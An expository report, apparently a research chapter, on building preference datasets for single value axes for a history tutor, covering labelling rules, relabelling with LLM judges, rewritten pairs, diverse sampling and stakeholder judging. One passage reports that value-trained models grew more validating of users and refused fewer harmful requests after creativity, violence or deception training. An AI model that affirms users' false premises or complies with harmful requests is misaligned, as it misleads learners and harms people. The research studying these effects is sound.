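Of the two tied responses, A is too hard for the fifteen-year-old and B is too easy, but the formula treats these faults as equally bad. A teacher who thinks a text that is too hard does more damage could count each level above the target twice, which would give A a distance of 2 and make B the winner. The formula also assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, which is convenient but probably not quite true.

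The same formula covers the simpler shapes. If the target is always 4, the response with more of the quality wins, as with Source. If the target is always 0, the response with less of it wins, as with Misleading.

The prompt x has to identify the intended reader. Suppose it doesn't, and half the judges have a ten-year-old in mind while the other half have a pupil in the last year of school in mind. They will split evenly between A and B, and also between a level-2 response and either of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split means equal rewards, so a reward model trained on these labels would give levels 1, 2 and 3 the same score. The dataset would contain no information about which of these levels suits which reader, even though each judge had applied the rule correctly.

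Storing the two levels as well as the winner allows the labels to be updated without collecting new judgements. If a school moves its target from 3 to 1, anyone can recompute the labels from the levels. *Let Guidelines Guide You* makes a similar point about reusing annotations when the guidelines stay the same but the set of labels changes.

The Schools of Thought axis has no target from which to compute a distance. Marxist and nationalist accounts of Indian independence are different kinds of interpretation, and neither is a higher level of the other. Labelling one school as better would train the tutor to favour it, but the Indian group wanted teachers to be able to vary the school so that students could explore different readings of the same facts. The useful label is the name of the school, which a teacher can later request.

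### A rule for geographic breadth

The MIT definition of Localization/Geographic Breadth leaves open whether a local or a global answer is better. Soni and colleagues report comments from the pilot discussions that are a better starting point for a labelling rule. One comment was about learning at school that Gutenberg invented the printing press, and finding out years later that Korean and Chinese printers had precursors to it. Another was about a US high-school student who asks for the first President. The speaker thought the model should "obviously tell me George Washington", but wanted an answer about printing to go beyond the West. The speaker admitted not knowing how to tell the two kinds of question apart.

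A labelling rule has to tell them apart. One possible test is whether the correct answer would change if the student lived in another country. The answer to a question about the first President would change, since India's was Rajendra Prasad. The history of printing is the same wherever the student lives. The following rule uses this test. It is an illustration that neither pilot group wrote or approved.

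1. The axis applies if two accurate answers could differ in the countries or regions they cover. Otherwise, answer "neutral".
2. If the correct answer would change with the student's country, the target is 0. If it would not, the target is 4.
3. At level 0, a response stays within one country or region. At level 4, it covers every region that played a substantial part and describes what happened in each.
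4. Ignore length, tone and reading level. If either response contains a factual error, set the pair aside.
5. Prefer the response closer to the target. If they are equally close, answer "neutral".

Level 4 is narrower than the whole world. For the Bengal famine of 1943, it would mean Bengal, Burma (whose rice exports stopped after the Japanese invasion) and London, where the war cabinet made shipping decisions.

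Suppose a US high-school student asks who invented printing. Both responses here are invented.

| Response | Text | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several people in different places developed it. Chinese printers were carving pages into wooden blocks by the ninth century, and Bi Sheng made movable clay type in the 1040s. Korean printers cast type in metal, and used it for a book that survives from 1377. Johannes Gutenberg built his press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. | 4 |
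| B | Johannes Gutenberg, a goldsmith from Mainz in Germany, built the first printing press in Europe around 1450. He cast separate metal letters that a printer could rearrange and use again, and pressed paper against them with a wooden screw press. His best-known book, a Latin Bible, came out around 1455, and printing then spread across Europe. | 0 |

The target is 4, so A wins because its distance from the target is 0 and the other response's is 4. When the same student asks who the first President was, the rule reverses the preference. A response that names only Washington is at level 0 and beats one that adds Rajendra Prasad and Sun Yat-sen. For the question "What does BCE stand for?", two accurate answers could hardly cover different regions, so the axis doesn't apply and the label is neutral.

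The two responses are almost the same length, and the words "in Europe" make B accurate. The most natural narrow answer, that Gutenberg invented printing, is false, and a pair containing it would train for accuracy as well as breadth. However, a broader answer to this question is also more complete, and no rewording of B would change that. To separate the two, the dataset would need other prompts, including ones like the President question, where the narrow answer is already complete.

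Applying the rule also requires knowing where the student lives. According to the pilot tutor's instructions, its users were in India, so "the first President" would normally mean Prasad. A judge who sees only the student's question might reasonably choose Washington, so the prompt that judges read should include the deployment instructions.

The test won't settle every question. Most European textbooks date the start of the Second World War to 1939, but a course in China might date it to the Japanese invasion of 1937. A judge who knows of the disagreement could set the target at 0, and one who considers the date settled could set it at 4. No author will foresee all such cases, so it makes sense to ask for them before labelling starts. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease did this for image labelling in *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021). They asked crowd workers to find pictures that were hard to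 classify under the question "Is there a dog in this image?", then decided those cases and added them to the instructions. One worker submitted a picture of a Chihuahua with the tag "toy dog". The researchers had thought only of children's toys and didn't know the term also covers small breeds.

### Splitting Fact/Power

The same method fails on the Indian group's Fact/Power axis at the second decision, the direction. The definition combines accuracy, citation and the alignment of different sources of power, which probably means the interests behind a claim. More of each is better, but the direction is unclear when one response has more of one part and less of another.

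If each of the three parts is either present or absent, there are eight kinds of response and 28 pairings of different kinds. In 19 of them, one response has everything the other has and more, so the verdict is clear. In the other nine, each response has something the other lacks. For example, one answer may be accurate but have no citation, while the other cites a real book but gets a date wrong. The definition does not rank accuracy and citation, so a judge who puts accuracy first will choose differently from one who puts citation first.

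The tagged passages make the axis even less clear. One describes British rule in India, weighing railways and schools against taxes, famines and partition, and ends by calling the verdict a matter of perspective. The other discusses how the editorial policies of the *New York Times* might shape its reporting on Palestinian deaths. Neither gives a source for its claims, so someone who learned the axis from the definition would mark both down, while someone who learned it from the passages might think it was about presenting several sides, or about media bias.

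The solution is to split the bundled axis into three rules. For accuracy, judges choose the response with fewer false claims. For citation, they choose the response that lets the reader trace more of its claims, and this rule applies only where a claim needs a source. For interests, they choose the response that better explains who stands behind a contested claim and what those people might gain from it. The Indian list already has an axis called Citation, and another called Wrong Premise/Inaccurate Information that could cover accuracy, so only the interests rule is new. Judges using the bundled axis would also be most likely to neglect interests, since errors and missing references are easier to spot.

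Published guidelines also bundle separate qualities into one rating. In *HelpSteer*, correctness covers both making no mistakes and including everything the instruction asked for. A response with five points, one of them wrong, might score the same as one with three correct points and two missing. Shan and Shao cite work in which breaking a criterion into yes/no items made automatic evaluation more reliable.

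Almost any quality can be divided further, but each split adds to the judges' work. It is reasonable to stop when two judges who follow the text can no longer reach opposite verdicts by weighting its parts differently. The participants who wanted fact and citation together also have a point, since they may have considered truth and traceability of little use without each other. Developers can still act on that view by combining the separate labels later, but they can't recover separate labels from combined ones.

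### Do examples fix meaning better than definitions?

Soni and colleagues say that clear definitions with examples reduce subjective interpretation. Some people would go further and rely mainly on the examples. The argument for relying mainly on examples has four premises.

1. A definition consists of words that also need interpreting, such as "key aspects" or "global context".
2. Judges can interpret those words differently while each believes they are following the definition.
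3. An example with a verdict settles at least one case without further interpretation.
4. Judges extend that verdict to new cases in the same way.

If all four claims are true, a set of examples should produce more consistent labels than a definition of similar length. The first two are hard to dispute, and given them we would expect the low agreement that Röttger and colleagues found in their control group. The third is true if the example comes with a verdict, but the passages from the pilot have no verdicts.

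The fourth matters most, and some evidence supports it. In one task set by Pradhan and colleagues, workers saw a robot dog labelled "not a dog". They then classified every stuffed toy correctly, although they hadn't been shown an example of one. With randomly chosen examples, workers classified 22% of the stuffed toys correctly.

The objection to examples is that each has many features besides the one it is meant to illustrate. In the pilot, both published passages for Source trace the history of a political word, "colonialism" in one and "terrorism" in the other. Both passages for Cultural Context concern harm done to Native Americans. A judge who saw only these passages could conclude that Source is about where words come from, and could overlook cultural context in an answer about a Mughal court.

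Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, found that annotators do copy such accidental patterns from examples. They studied 14 language-understanding datasets that crowd workers had written from instructions. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared a few wording patterns, and about 61% of the collected items repeated them. The researchers also asked ten graduate students to write questions about the duration of events. "How long" questions made up 68% of the total when the instructions included examples and 38% when they did not. The participants in both cases wrote text rather than judging it, so the effect on preference labels could be smaller. But judges also have to infer a pattern from examples, and larger sets of examples did not reliably prevent copying in the study.

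In their main experiment, Pradhan and colleagues compared five versions of the instructions on six labelling tasks, with nine workers per version. Average accuracy across the tasks was 72% without examples, 78% with random examples, 86% with images of ambiguous cases, and 89% with only a short tag and verdict for each ambiguous case. Accuracy was higher with the tags than with the images on all six tasks, and adding the images to the tags made little difference on average.

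A tag such as "inanimate objects: no" states how to treat one kind of difficult case, so it is neither a definition nor an example. Workers had to guess from the images which feature mattered, whereas the tags named it. Results may differ for qualities that people recognise but can't easily define, because dogs are an easier subject than cultural context and the researchers knew the right answers in these tasks. Still, the result suggests that a good labelling rule should include decided borderline cases, each with a sentence naming the feature that decided it. The participants' comment about Presidents and printing is useful because it gives two cases with opposite verdicts, to which the rule adds the feature that separates them.

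### Turning tagged passages into pairs

Comparing matched pairs can rule out some accidental influences on the labels. If two responses share a topic, style and length, none of these can explain why one was preferred. The pilot passages are not paired, so each needs a matching passage.

The Source passage about terrorism dates the term to the 18th century, when it described the French Revolutionary government's violence against its opponents, and then lists later uses for anarchists, communists and nationalists. It cites no source. The first step is to find the student's question in the conversation record, and the second is to ask the participants who tagged the passage whether they saw it as a good or a bad example.

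If members of the group tagged the passage for its missing sources, a writer can produce a partner that makes the same claims in the same order but cites a dictionary for the word's first use and a historian for its later uses, with a few words trimmed elsewhere to keep the length equal. The partner is the preferred response. If they tagged the passage because it explains where the word came from, some of the group understood "origin of the source" as the origin of the subject matter, and the group needs to discuss the definition again before anyone writes a pair.

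Someone who didn't write the partner response should then apply the rule to both responses without knowing which is meant to win. If they pick the wrong one or neither, that suggests a fault in the pair or the rule, and the clause they relied on often shows which. Once the pair works, the axis needs more pairs with different topics and tones, so that they don't all share the same incidental feature. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each annotator a different random sample from a varied pool of examples.

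Soni and colleagues published eight tagged passages. Converting them in this way would give at most eight pairs, which is enough to illustrate a few rules but far too few to train a model.

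## Obtaining comparisons for an axis

Someone building an axis-specific dataset needs pairs of responses to apply the labelling rule to. They can relabel pairs from public datasets, write new pairs that differ mainly on the axis, or have a model generate new answers for people to compare. These sources differ in cost, control (how close the axis is to being the only difference between two responses) and coverage (how many kinds of prompt, and how much of the axis, the pairs include). The most useful evidence on each source comes from work on text models in which researchers, not stakeholders, chose the axes.

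### Asking a judge about one value at a time

Relabelling keeps each prompt and its two responses from a public dataset, ignores the old label for overall quality, and has a judge apply one rule to the pair.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, used this method to find which principles existing human labels reflected. They took pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two public datasets in which people had compared answers to often risky requests, and 21 principles from the seed list of Collective Constitutional AI. For each pair, they gave GPT-4o the prompt, both responses and one principle at a time, and asked which response followed the principle better. GPT-4o could also answer that neither clearly did.

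A language model answers such a question by assigning a probability to each option, and the method takes the most probable option as the label. The figures in this table are invented.

| Pair | Response A | Response B | No preference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | A |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.20 | A |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Neutral |

Pairs 1 and 2 get the same label, although the judge is almost undecided about pair 2. A dataset builder who stores all three probabilities can later drop the doubtful pairs. Some axes, such as length, don't need a judge, because a program can count the characters in each response.

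Because Buyl and colleagues had 21 separate labels for each pair, they could also see how often the principles conflicted. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In the rest, either every principle was neutral or all those that weren't neutral agreed. The most useful pairs for training on a single axis are those where the other axes are neutral or favour the opposite response, because training can't separate two qualities if the preferred response always has more of both.

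When the principles agreed on a response, the human annotators still preferred the other one in 28.9% of HH-RLHF cases and 14.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF cases. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the annotators may have cared about something outside the 21 principles, or GPT-4o may have misapplied the principles.

GPT-4o supplied the agreed verdicts, and its own overall preferences contradicted them less than 1% of the time, compared with 7–9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8–16% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o may simply apply the principles consistently, but the low rate gives some reason to worry that it tends to choose the response it prefers overall, whichever principle is in the prompt. If so, its labels for an axis would measure overall quality instead.

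The method assumes a judge that applies every principle perfectly, but Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that many principles are too vague to apply that way. A full labelling rule would reduce how much the judge has to guess.

### Sorting existing pairs by the values they show

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models on relabelled data. They pooled HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer 2, then used Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, a small open model, to list the values in each response separately, in free-form text. For each target value, they kept the pairs in which exactly one response showed the value and marked that response as preferred, flipping the original label where necessary.

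In an invented example, two responses address a student who has failed an exam. Response A sets out a clear revision timetable, while Response B sympathises first and then gives vaguer advice. The original annotator chose A, but only B shows empathy, so B becomes the preferred response in the empathy dataset.

Arora and colleagues chose 15 values by hand from those with at least 500 usable pairs. They included deception and violence to study their effect on safety, and they discourage training on such values for any other purpose. The table lists seven of the 15, with the results of a human check in the last column.

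| Value | Label kept | Label flipped | Total pairs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 31,157 | 35,352 | 66,509 | 38% |
| Honesty | 14,286 | 17,197 | 31,483 | 84% |
| Creativity | 15,570 | 15,209 | 30,779 | 73% |
| Curiosity | 7,306 | 8,452 | 15,758 | 54% |
| Justice | 1,859 | 1,731 | 3,590 | 79% |
| Deception | 685 | 1,095 | 1,780 | 97% |
| Violence | 230 | 407 | 637 | 99% |

For the check, the researchers sampled 100 preferred responses per value and showed each to three annotators. The annotators saw the target value alongside three decoys and could select any, all or none of the four. Precision is the share of responses for which at least one annotator selected the target, and its mean over the 15 values was 76.67%. Arora and colleagues attribute the low precision for empathy to chatbots being empathetic by default, so that people notice empathy only when a response shows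 more of it than usual.

The mean counts every value equally. Precision falls to about 64% when weighted by the number of pairs, because the largest dataset, empathy, has the lowest precision. The check also covered only the preferred response in each pair, so it would miss pairs in which the other response was just as sympathetic and there was no contrast on the axis. Such pairs are quite possible when responses tend to show the quality by default.

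The method also treats a value as either present or absent, so it excludes a pair of sympathetic answers from the empathy data even if one is far more sympathetic. It may miss an axis that stakeholders defined for one setting, because a model listing values in its own words will easily produce "honesty" but may never produce "geographic breadth". For such an axis, it is better to show a judge both responses and ask about the axis directly, as Buyl and colleagues did.

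### What the relabelled pairs changed in training

Arora and colleagues used DPO to train eight open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, producing a separate version of each model for every value. They compared this training with a system prompt that told the model to express the value. Each version then answered 6,360 writing requests on 212 political topics, such as environmental sustainability and the regulation of cryptocurrency. To count how often the target value appeared in the answers, they used the same Mistral model that had sorted the training pairs.

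The results for the three versions of OLMo-2, a 13-billion-parameter model, are averages over the 15 values.

| Version of OLMo-2 | Neither | Prompt only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (pretrained only) | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.8% | 25.5% | 4.1% | 30.9% |
| Instruct | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

In the Instruct version, the prompt produced almost all of the increase in how often the model expressed the target value. DPO raised that rate by 1.2 percentage points on its own and by 2.6 points when added to the prompt. Across all the fine-tuned and Instruct models, adding DPO to the prompt raised it by 2.6 to 5.9 points. The pretrained models didn't respond to a prompt alone and needed both methods to express the target value with any regularity.

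These figures are discouraging for anyone planning to build a dataset, since a system prompt takes almost no effort to write. But the weak effect is partly due to the settings. The main results use β = 0.1. Lowering β to 0.01, which lets the model move further from its starting point, raised the rate with both methods from 17% to 55% for open-mindedness and from 22% to 51% for creativity, averaged over all the models.

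The number of pairs was a poor predictor of how often a value appeared in the answers. Justice, with 3,590 pairs, appeared in about half of the answers or more at every setting of β, while curiosity, with over four times as many pairs, never appeared in much more than 25%. The political topics may explain some of the difference, because an essay on fascism is likely to discuss justice regardless of training. Another weakness is that the same model selected the pairs and scored the answers. If it mislabels friendly filler as empathy, training on its labels will produce more filler, which it will then score as empathy.

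Training also changed behaviour that nobody had targeted. Arora and colleagues tested the models on AnthroBench, a set of prompts for measuring human-like behaviour, and used another language model to judge the responses. Whatever the target value, the models showed more empathy and more validation (affirming the user's opinions and feelings as legitimate). In the Mistral Instruct model, training for open-mindedness produced the most empathetic language, and training for humour led to claims of having a physical body. More validation would be a problem in a history tutor, which should correct a pupil's false premise instead of affirming it.

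To measure refusals, the researchers gave the models harmful instructions from AdvBench. Refusals rose after training for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and fell after training for violence or deception. They fell furthest after training for creativity. One possible reason is that a story or poem written in answer to a harmful request can count as creative, whereas a refusal rarely does. If the creativity data contain many pairs in which such an answer is preferred to a refusal, training on them also rewards compliance. The paper does not test this explanation.

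The researchers measured these side effects with both the training and the system prompt applied. In most of the models, the prompt affected the target values much more than the training did, so it may also have caused much of the validation and the change in refusals.

### What flipping rewards

In the exam example, flipping the label makes sympathy more likely, but it also makes vague advice more likely. This happens whenever the response that shows the value is worse in some other way. Flipped pairs are common, as the original annotators had preferred the other response in 53% of pairs in the empathy data and 52% over all 15 datasets.

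Discarding the flipped pairs would make the data worse for learning about one axis. Every preferred response would then be both the more empathetic one and the one that annotators had liked better overall, so the data would not indicate which of the two qualities training was meant to increase. With the flipped pairs included, the preferred response is always the more empathetic one, but it is the annotators' overall favourite only about half the time.

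The Bradley–Terry model shows how far this balance goes. Consider a reward model that can see only which response the original annotators preferred. The reward gap that best fits the relabelled data is the logarithm of kept labels over flipped labels:

- for empathy, ln(31,157 / 35,352) ≈ −0.13
- for violence, ln(230 / 407) ≈ −0.57

A gap of −0.13 is close to zero, so the empathy data penalise overall quality only slightly. The violence data reward whatever made annotators reject a response, whether that was the violence, an error or poor writing.

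Balance on overall preference doesn't guarantee balance on every quality. Empathetic responses might contain more factual errors than the alternatives and still be preferred half the time because people like their tone. Arora and colleagues found almost no change on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, which suggests that flipping did not greatly harm the models' knowledge. They attribute this to the source datasets, which other researchers had built to improve instruction following and question answering. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, varied more, and they report no separate results for flipped and unflipped pairs.

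A dataset builder can reduce the risk by checking the flipped pairs for specific faults. The illustrative rule for geographic breadth sets aside any pair that contains a factual error. HelpSteer 2 includes separate correctness ratings, so a builder could keep only the flipped pairs whose two responses have the same correctness rating. Each such check makes the dataset smaller, which is a concern for a value that starts with only 637 pairs.

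### Writing pairs that differ in one respect

A builder can write two responses that differ only on the axis instead of searching for them. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *EVALUESTEER* to test whether reward models and LLM judges can pick the response that suits a particular person. They didn't train anything on these responses, but their procedure would also work for training data.

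The researchers used two value axes from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. They also chose four style axes: verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

They matched 24 statements from the survey with questions that people had asked chatbots, taken from the public PRISM dataset. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each question, one for each side of the survey statement. The answers had to read like ordinary replies and could not mention the survey. A second set of prompts then produced contrasting versions of each answer, such as a verbose one and a concise one, with instructions to preserve the exact meaning and keep the other qualities natural.

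For each question and style axis, this gives four texts: two opposing answers, each written at two levels of the style. Of the six possible pairs, two differ only in style, two differ only in opinion, and two differ in both.

Ghate and colleagues report 165,888 pairs, which is the product of several numbers:

24 questions × 4 style axes × 6 pairs × 288 user profiles = 165,888

Each profile describes an imaginary user with a set of preferred styles and values drawn from a real survey respondent. Without the profiles, there are 576 different pairs of responses, made from 384 texts. That is enough for a controlled test, but it would be a narrow dataset for training because the pairs cover only 24 questions.

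The rewriting changed the intended qualities. Verbose versions averaged 218 words, while concise ones averaged 49. The hard-to-read versions scored at a US school grade level of 21.9, compared with 10.8 for the easy ones. Three annotators also checked 200 texts and judged nearly all acceptable.

The rewrites also changed other qualities. Sentences averaged 28 words in the verbose versions and 13 in the concise ones, which makes the verbose texts harder to read as well as longer. The rewriting prompt encouraged this with an instruction to use more complex sentences. It also included an instruction to add examples and background, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction to preserve the exact meaning. For the confident versions, GPT-4o was told to remove every hedge and present arguments as established facts, so a history answer rewritten that way may no longer be accurate.

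These problems are worse for axes that concern content. A writer can make an account of the Bengal famine warmer without changing its claims, but can't make it geographically broader without adding new ones. For opinions, Ghate and colleagues had GPT-4o write each answer separately, which gives less control over length and detail than rewriting one text. Someone building a dataset for breadth would need to do something similar, then edit the answers so that they differ only in breadth.

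In the tests, the best models chose the right response more than 99% of the time when the prompt contained only the relevant preferences. When it contained the whole profile, with about 200 statements of the user's values and four of their preferred styles, no model got above 75%. The first figure is inflated because the researchers had kept only the questions on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when it saw just the relevant information. Still, the drop is large, and both conditions used the same pairs. An LLM judge that labels one axis should therefore see the rule for that axis and not the stakeholders' entire list.

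The pairs in which value and style conflict are even more relevant to labelling. In each pair, one response matched only the user's values and the other matched only their preferred style. When the prompt didn't say which mattered more, all six models favoured style, by about 33 percentage points on average. The bias remained when the researchers cut the profile to four value statements and four style statements, so the length of the value section does not explain it.

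Without any profile, the models tended to prefer secular answers and, with some exceptions, long, formal and difficult ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise answers. A judge with such preferences may choose the more formal of two answers even when the rule concerns only breadth. Matching the answers on style prevents this.

### Fresh answers for people to compare

Instead of relabelling or writing pairs, a builder can collect new questions, generate several answers to each and have people choose between them. This can produce contrasts that did not arise in existing pairs and that no one thought to write. The usual way to get several answers is temperature sampling, in which the model answers the same prompt repeatedly and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token.

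*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) showed that the candidate answers are often too alike to reveal a preference. In the paper's example, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, someone who wants a religious reply can only pick the best of them, and the label doesn't record that preference.

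To measure the problem, the researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts and edited three answers to each by hand, so that two took opposite sides of a value axis and one was balanced. For most prompts, the axis was one of the two from the World Values Survey that Ghate and colleagues also used. About 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, chose between these answers and one from an ordinary Llama model. Their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive sides of the two axes, and these scores matched only 41% of the human scores.

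Drawing more samples helps very little. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability p each time, the chance of getting at least one in a set of four is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

Temperature sampling produced at least one traditional answer in 15% of sets, averaged over the models. If every prompt is equally likely to get a traditional answer, the probability p that any one answer is traditional is about 0.04. A 60% chance of getting at least one would then require about 23 answers per prompt. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more randomness in the choice of words doesn't necessarily change the values in the answer.

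Zhang and colleagues instead used what they call negatively correlated sampling, prompting one model for all the answers at once with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Each answer is conditioned on the ones before it, so a secular answer makes another secular one less likely. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%, though neither kind of value was mentioned in the instruction.

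The wider choice of answers also affected what models could learn. The researchers took prompts from PRISM and built three datasets that differed only in where the candidate answers came from. GPT-4o chose the answer that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices by several methods, including DPO. With temperature-sampled candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on the target value at about the rate expected by chance, even when 21 models supplied the candidates. The fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of the time when trained on negatively correlated candidates from a single model.

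GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the high win rates partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. That doesn't affect the comparison between the datasets, because the same judge scored them all.

The researchers then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose from three negatively correlated answers and one ordinary Llama answer. They judged answers to set prompts and to prompts they wrote themselves, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 set prompts. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

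Annotators in this project chose the answer they preferred overall, so the labels have the same ambiguity as those in older datasets. Their explanations reduce this ambiguity somewhat, because they show which quality each annotator had in mind. A dataset for a specific axis would need a labelling rule in place of the question about overall preference.

The request for answers would also need to change. An instruction to "represent diverse values" doesn't specify what should vary, so the answers may differ in tone, length and opinion at once. For the history tutor, a builder could ask for four answers that cover different numbers of regions, all at the same length and reading level. This should give a better range on the axis and fewer accidental differences, although Zhang and colleagues did not test an instruction that specific.

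### Comparing cost, control and coverage

| Source | Main cost | Control | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled pairs | Running a judge over existing data, and checking a sample by hand | Low, since the responses also differ in other ways | Many topics, but only the contrasts that existing answers contain |
| Written pairs | Designing the rewrites and checking the results | High for style, lower for content | Only the questions and contrasts that the writer chose |
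| Fresh answers | Paying people to judge them | Moderate if the request fixes length and style | The setting's own questions, with a range that depends on the sampling |

People's time is by far the largest expense. Zhang and colleagues paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. If judging a pair takes two minutes, three judgements on each of 5,000 pairs would take 500 hours and cost between $14,000 and $45,000. An LLM judge would cost far less, and a builder could use some of the savings to pay teachers to check its labels.

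Relabelling existing pairs is a sensible first step even if it supplies few of the final pairs. Running the labelling rule over a few thousand shows how often the axis applies and how often the two answers in a pair differ on it. Arora and colleagues found tens of thousands of candidate pairs for common qualities such as honesty. But an axis such as Schools of Thought applies to few questions outside history and politics, so general datasets may contain hardly any useful pairs for it.

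Rewriting suits Comprehension Level, because a writer can simplify an answer without changing most of its claims. For Localization, fresh answers to pupils' own questions are likely to be more useful, since the right breadth depends on the question. A builder who combines several sources should still take both responses in a pair from the same one. If one model writes all the broad answers and another writes all the narrow ones, a reward model can score well by recognising the first model's style, without learning anything about geography.

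## Ties and disagreement among the people who judge

Two people who apply the same labelling rule to the same pair of responses may choose different winners, and some will answer that neither response is better. The dataset builder has to decide whose judgments to collect and how to turn a divided vote into a label.

### What a split vote can mean

Suppose ten teachers compare two answers about the Bengal famine of 1943 on geographic breadth. Six choose the answer that also covers Burma and London, and four choose the one that covers only Bengal. Some votes may be noise, for example if a tired teacher clicked the wrong button. The rule may be unclear, so that one teacher counts a passing mention of London as coverage and another doesn't. Or the teachers may agree about what each answer covers but hold different positions on the axis, perhaps because some are preparing pupils for an exam on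 Indian history.

Adding judges averages out noise, and rewriting a clause more clearly fixes an unclear rule. Neither helps when judges hold different positions. Stakeholders have to settle those differences by choosing a target or by letting each user request a level.

These cases are easier to tell apart if judges record each response's level as well as the winner. If all ten teachers put the broad answer at level 4 and the narrow one at level 0 but still choose different winners, they differ in position. If they disagree about the levels, the cause is noise or the rule, and the builder can ask the same teachers again a week later to find out which. A teacher who gives the same unusual level twice is probably reading the rule differently from the others.

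Discussion can also reduce disagreement. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on public space in Montreal, reports an exercise in which 12 residents scored images of 20 streets for accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. They first scored the images alone, then discussed them in three groups and gave each image a group score. The group scores agreed more closely than the individual scores on all four criteria, though less closely on inclusivity than on aesthetics. Discussion may not explain all of the increase, since combining four people's opinions reduces noise even if the four never speak. But *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) notes that some discussions led participants to reinterpret a criterion or look at different details. Part of the original disagreement was therefore probably about what the criteria meant.

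### Who should judge

The people who defined an axis know best what they meant by it, but there are usually few of them, as in the CALMA pilot. They may also agree because of something they said in their meeting but never wrote down. Teachers who missed the meeting are a better test of the written rule, and they still know what pupils need from a history tutor. Hired annotators can label far more pairs but have no stake in the tutor.

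The choice of annotators matters more when the rule asks for each annotator's own view, because that choice then partly determines the labels. If the rule instead specifies what to prefer, an annotator's own taste should have little influence, and the experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that detailed guidelines can bring strangers close to agreement.

One sensible arrangement is for the people who defined the axis to decide the hard cases and label a few hundred pairs. Others from the same setting can then label those pairs using only the written rule. If the two sets of labels match, hired annotators can take over most of the work.

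### From residents' criteria to a trained image model

In *LIVS* (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces), by Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025), stakeholders defined the criteria and also judged the pairs. It is probably the closest published example of what CALMA proposed, but the model makes images, not text. The researchers worked for two years with 30 community organisations in Montreal. They wanted a model whose pictures of parks, streets and squares reflected what residents value in a public space.

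In six workshops, 28 participants looked at pairs of images of existing places and described their reactions. The workshops produced 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages. The team merged these into 35 intermediate criteria, which participants ranked and refined in another workshop and 34 interviews. The six criteria that remained were accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

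At a separate workshop, small groups of residents, each with a computer scientist and an urban architect, wrote 440 prompts. GPT-4o added about 2,910 more. The researchers then generated up to 20 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image model, and kept the four that differed most.

Eighteen participants compared these images in pairs. Each comparison showed three of the six criteria, chosen at random, because people in early trials had found all six too demanding. For each criterion, the participant moved a slider towards the better image or left it in the middle. The instructions asked for personal judgment and experience, so this was descriptive labelling in Röttger and colleagues' sense. The researchers estimated that a batch of 750 comparisons took about four hours. Cleaning the data left 37,710 usable comparisons, and they used 35,510 of them to train the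 image model with DPO.

DPO needs a single winner for each pair, so the researchers took a majority vote across each participant's own judgments on the different criteria, not across participants. If a participant preferred the left image for safety and comfort but the right one for inclusivity, the left image won. The training data were therefore not axis-specific and did not record that the participant had preferred the losing image for inclusivity.

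Mushkani and colleagues also trained versions of the model on single criteria, but report only sample images from them. For a shopping mall with ramps, the version trained on accessibility produced an image with more stairs than the original model's. One image proves little, but it shows why dataset builders should check a trained model for the specific features stakeholders asked for.

### Half the test answers were neutral

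In a later workshop, 25 participants compared images from the tuned model with images from the original. They preferred the tuned model's image in 700 comparisons and the original's in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. The first paper gives the total as 2,200, but the later ones give 2,100, which is the sum of the three counts. (The gap between the 37,710 usable comparisons and the 35,510 used for training is also exactly 2,200. The papers don't explain it, and it should not be read as a count of discarded neutral labels.)

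How successful the training looks depends on how one counts the neutral answers:

| Treatment of neutral answers | Share for the tuned model |
|---|---|
| Count only outright wins, out of all comparisons | 33% |
| Count each neutral answer as half a win | 60% |
| Leave neutral answers out | 70% |

Mushkani gives a 95% confidence interval of 67.1% to 72.8% for the last figure. The calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but 25 people made about 84 each, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

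The results by criterion appear only in charts. Raters preferred the tuned model more strongly on comfort and invitingness, and gave more neutral answers on inclusivity and diversity. The tuned model's images often had clearer walkways and more seating, but did not reliably include ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages.

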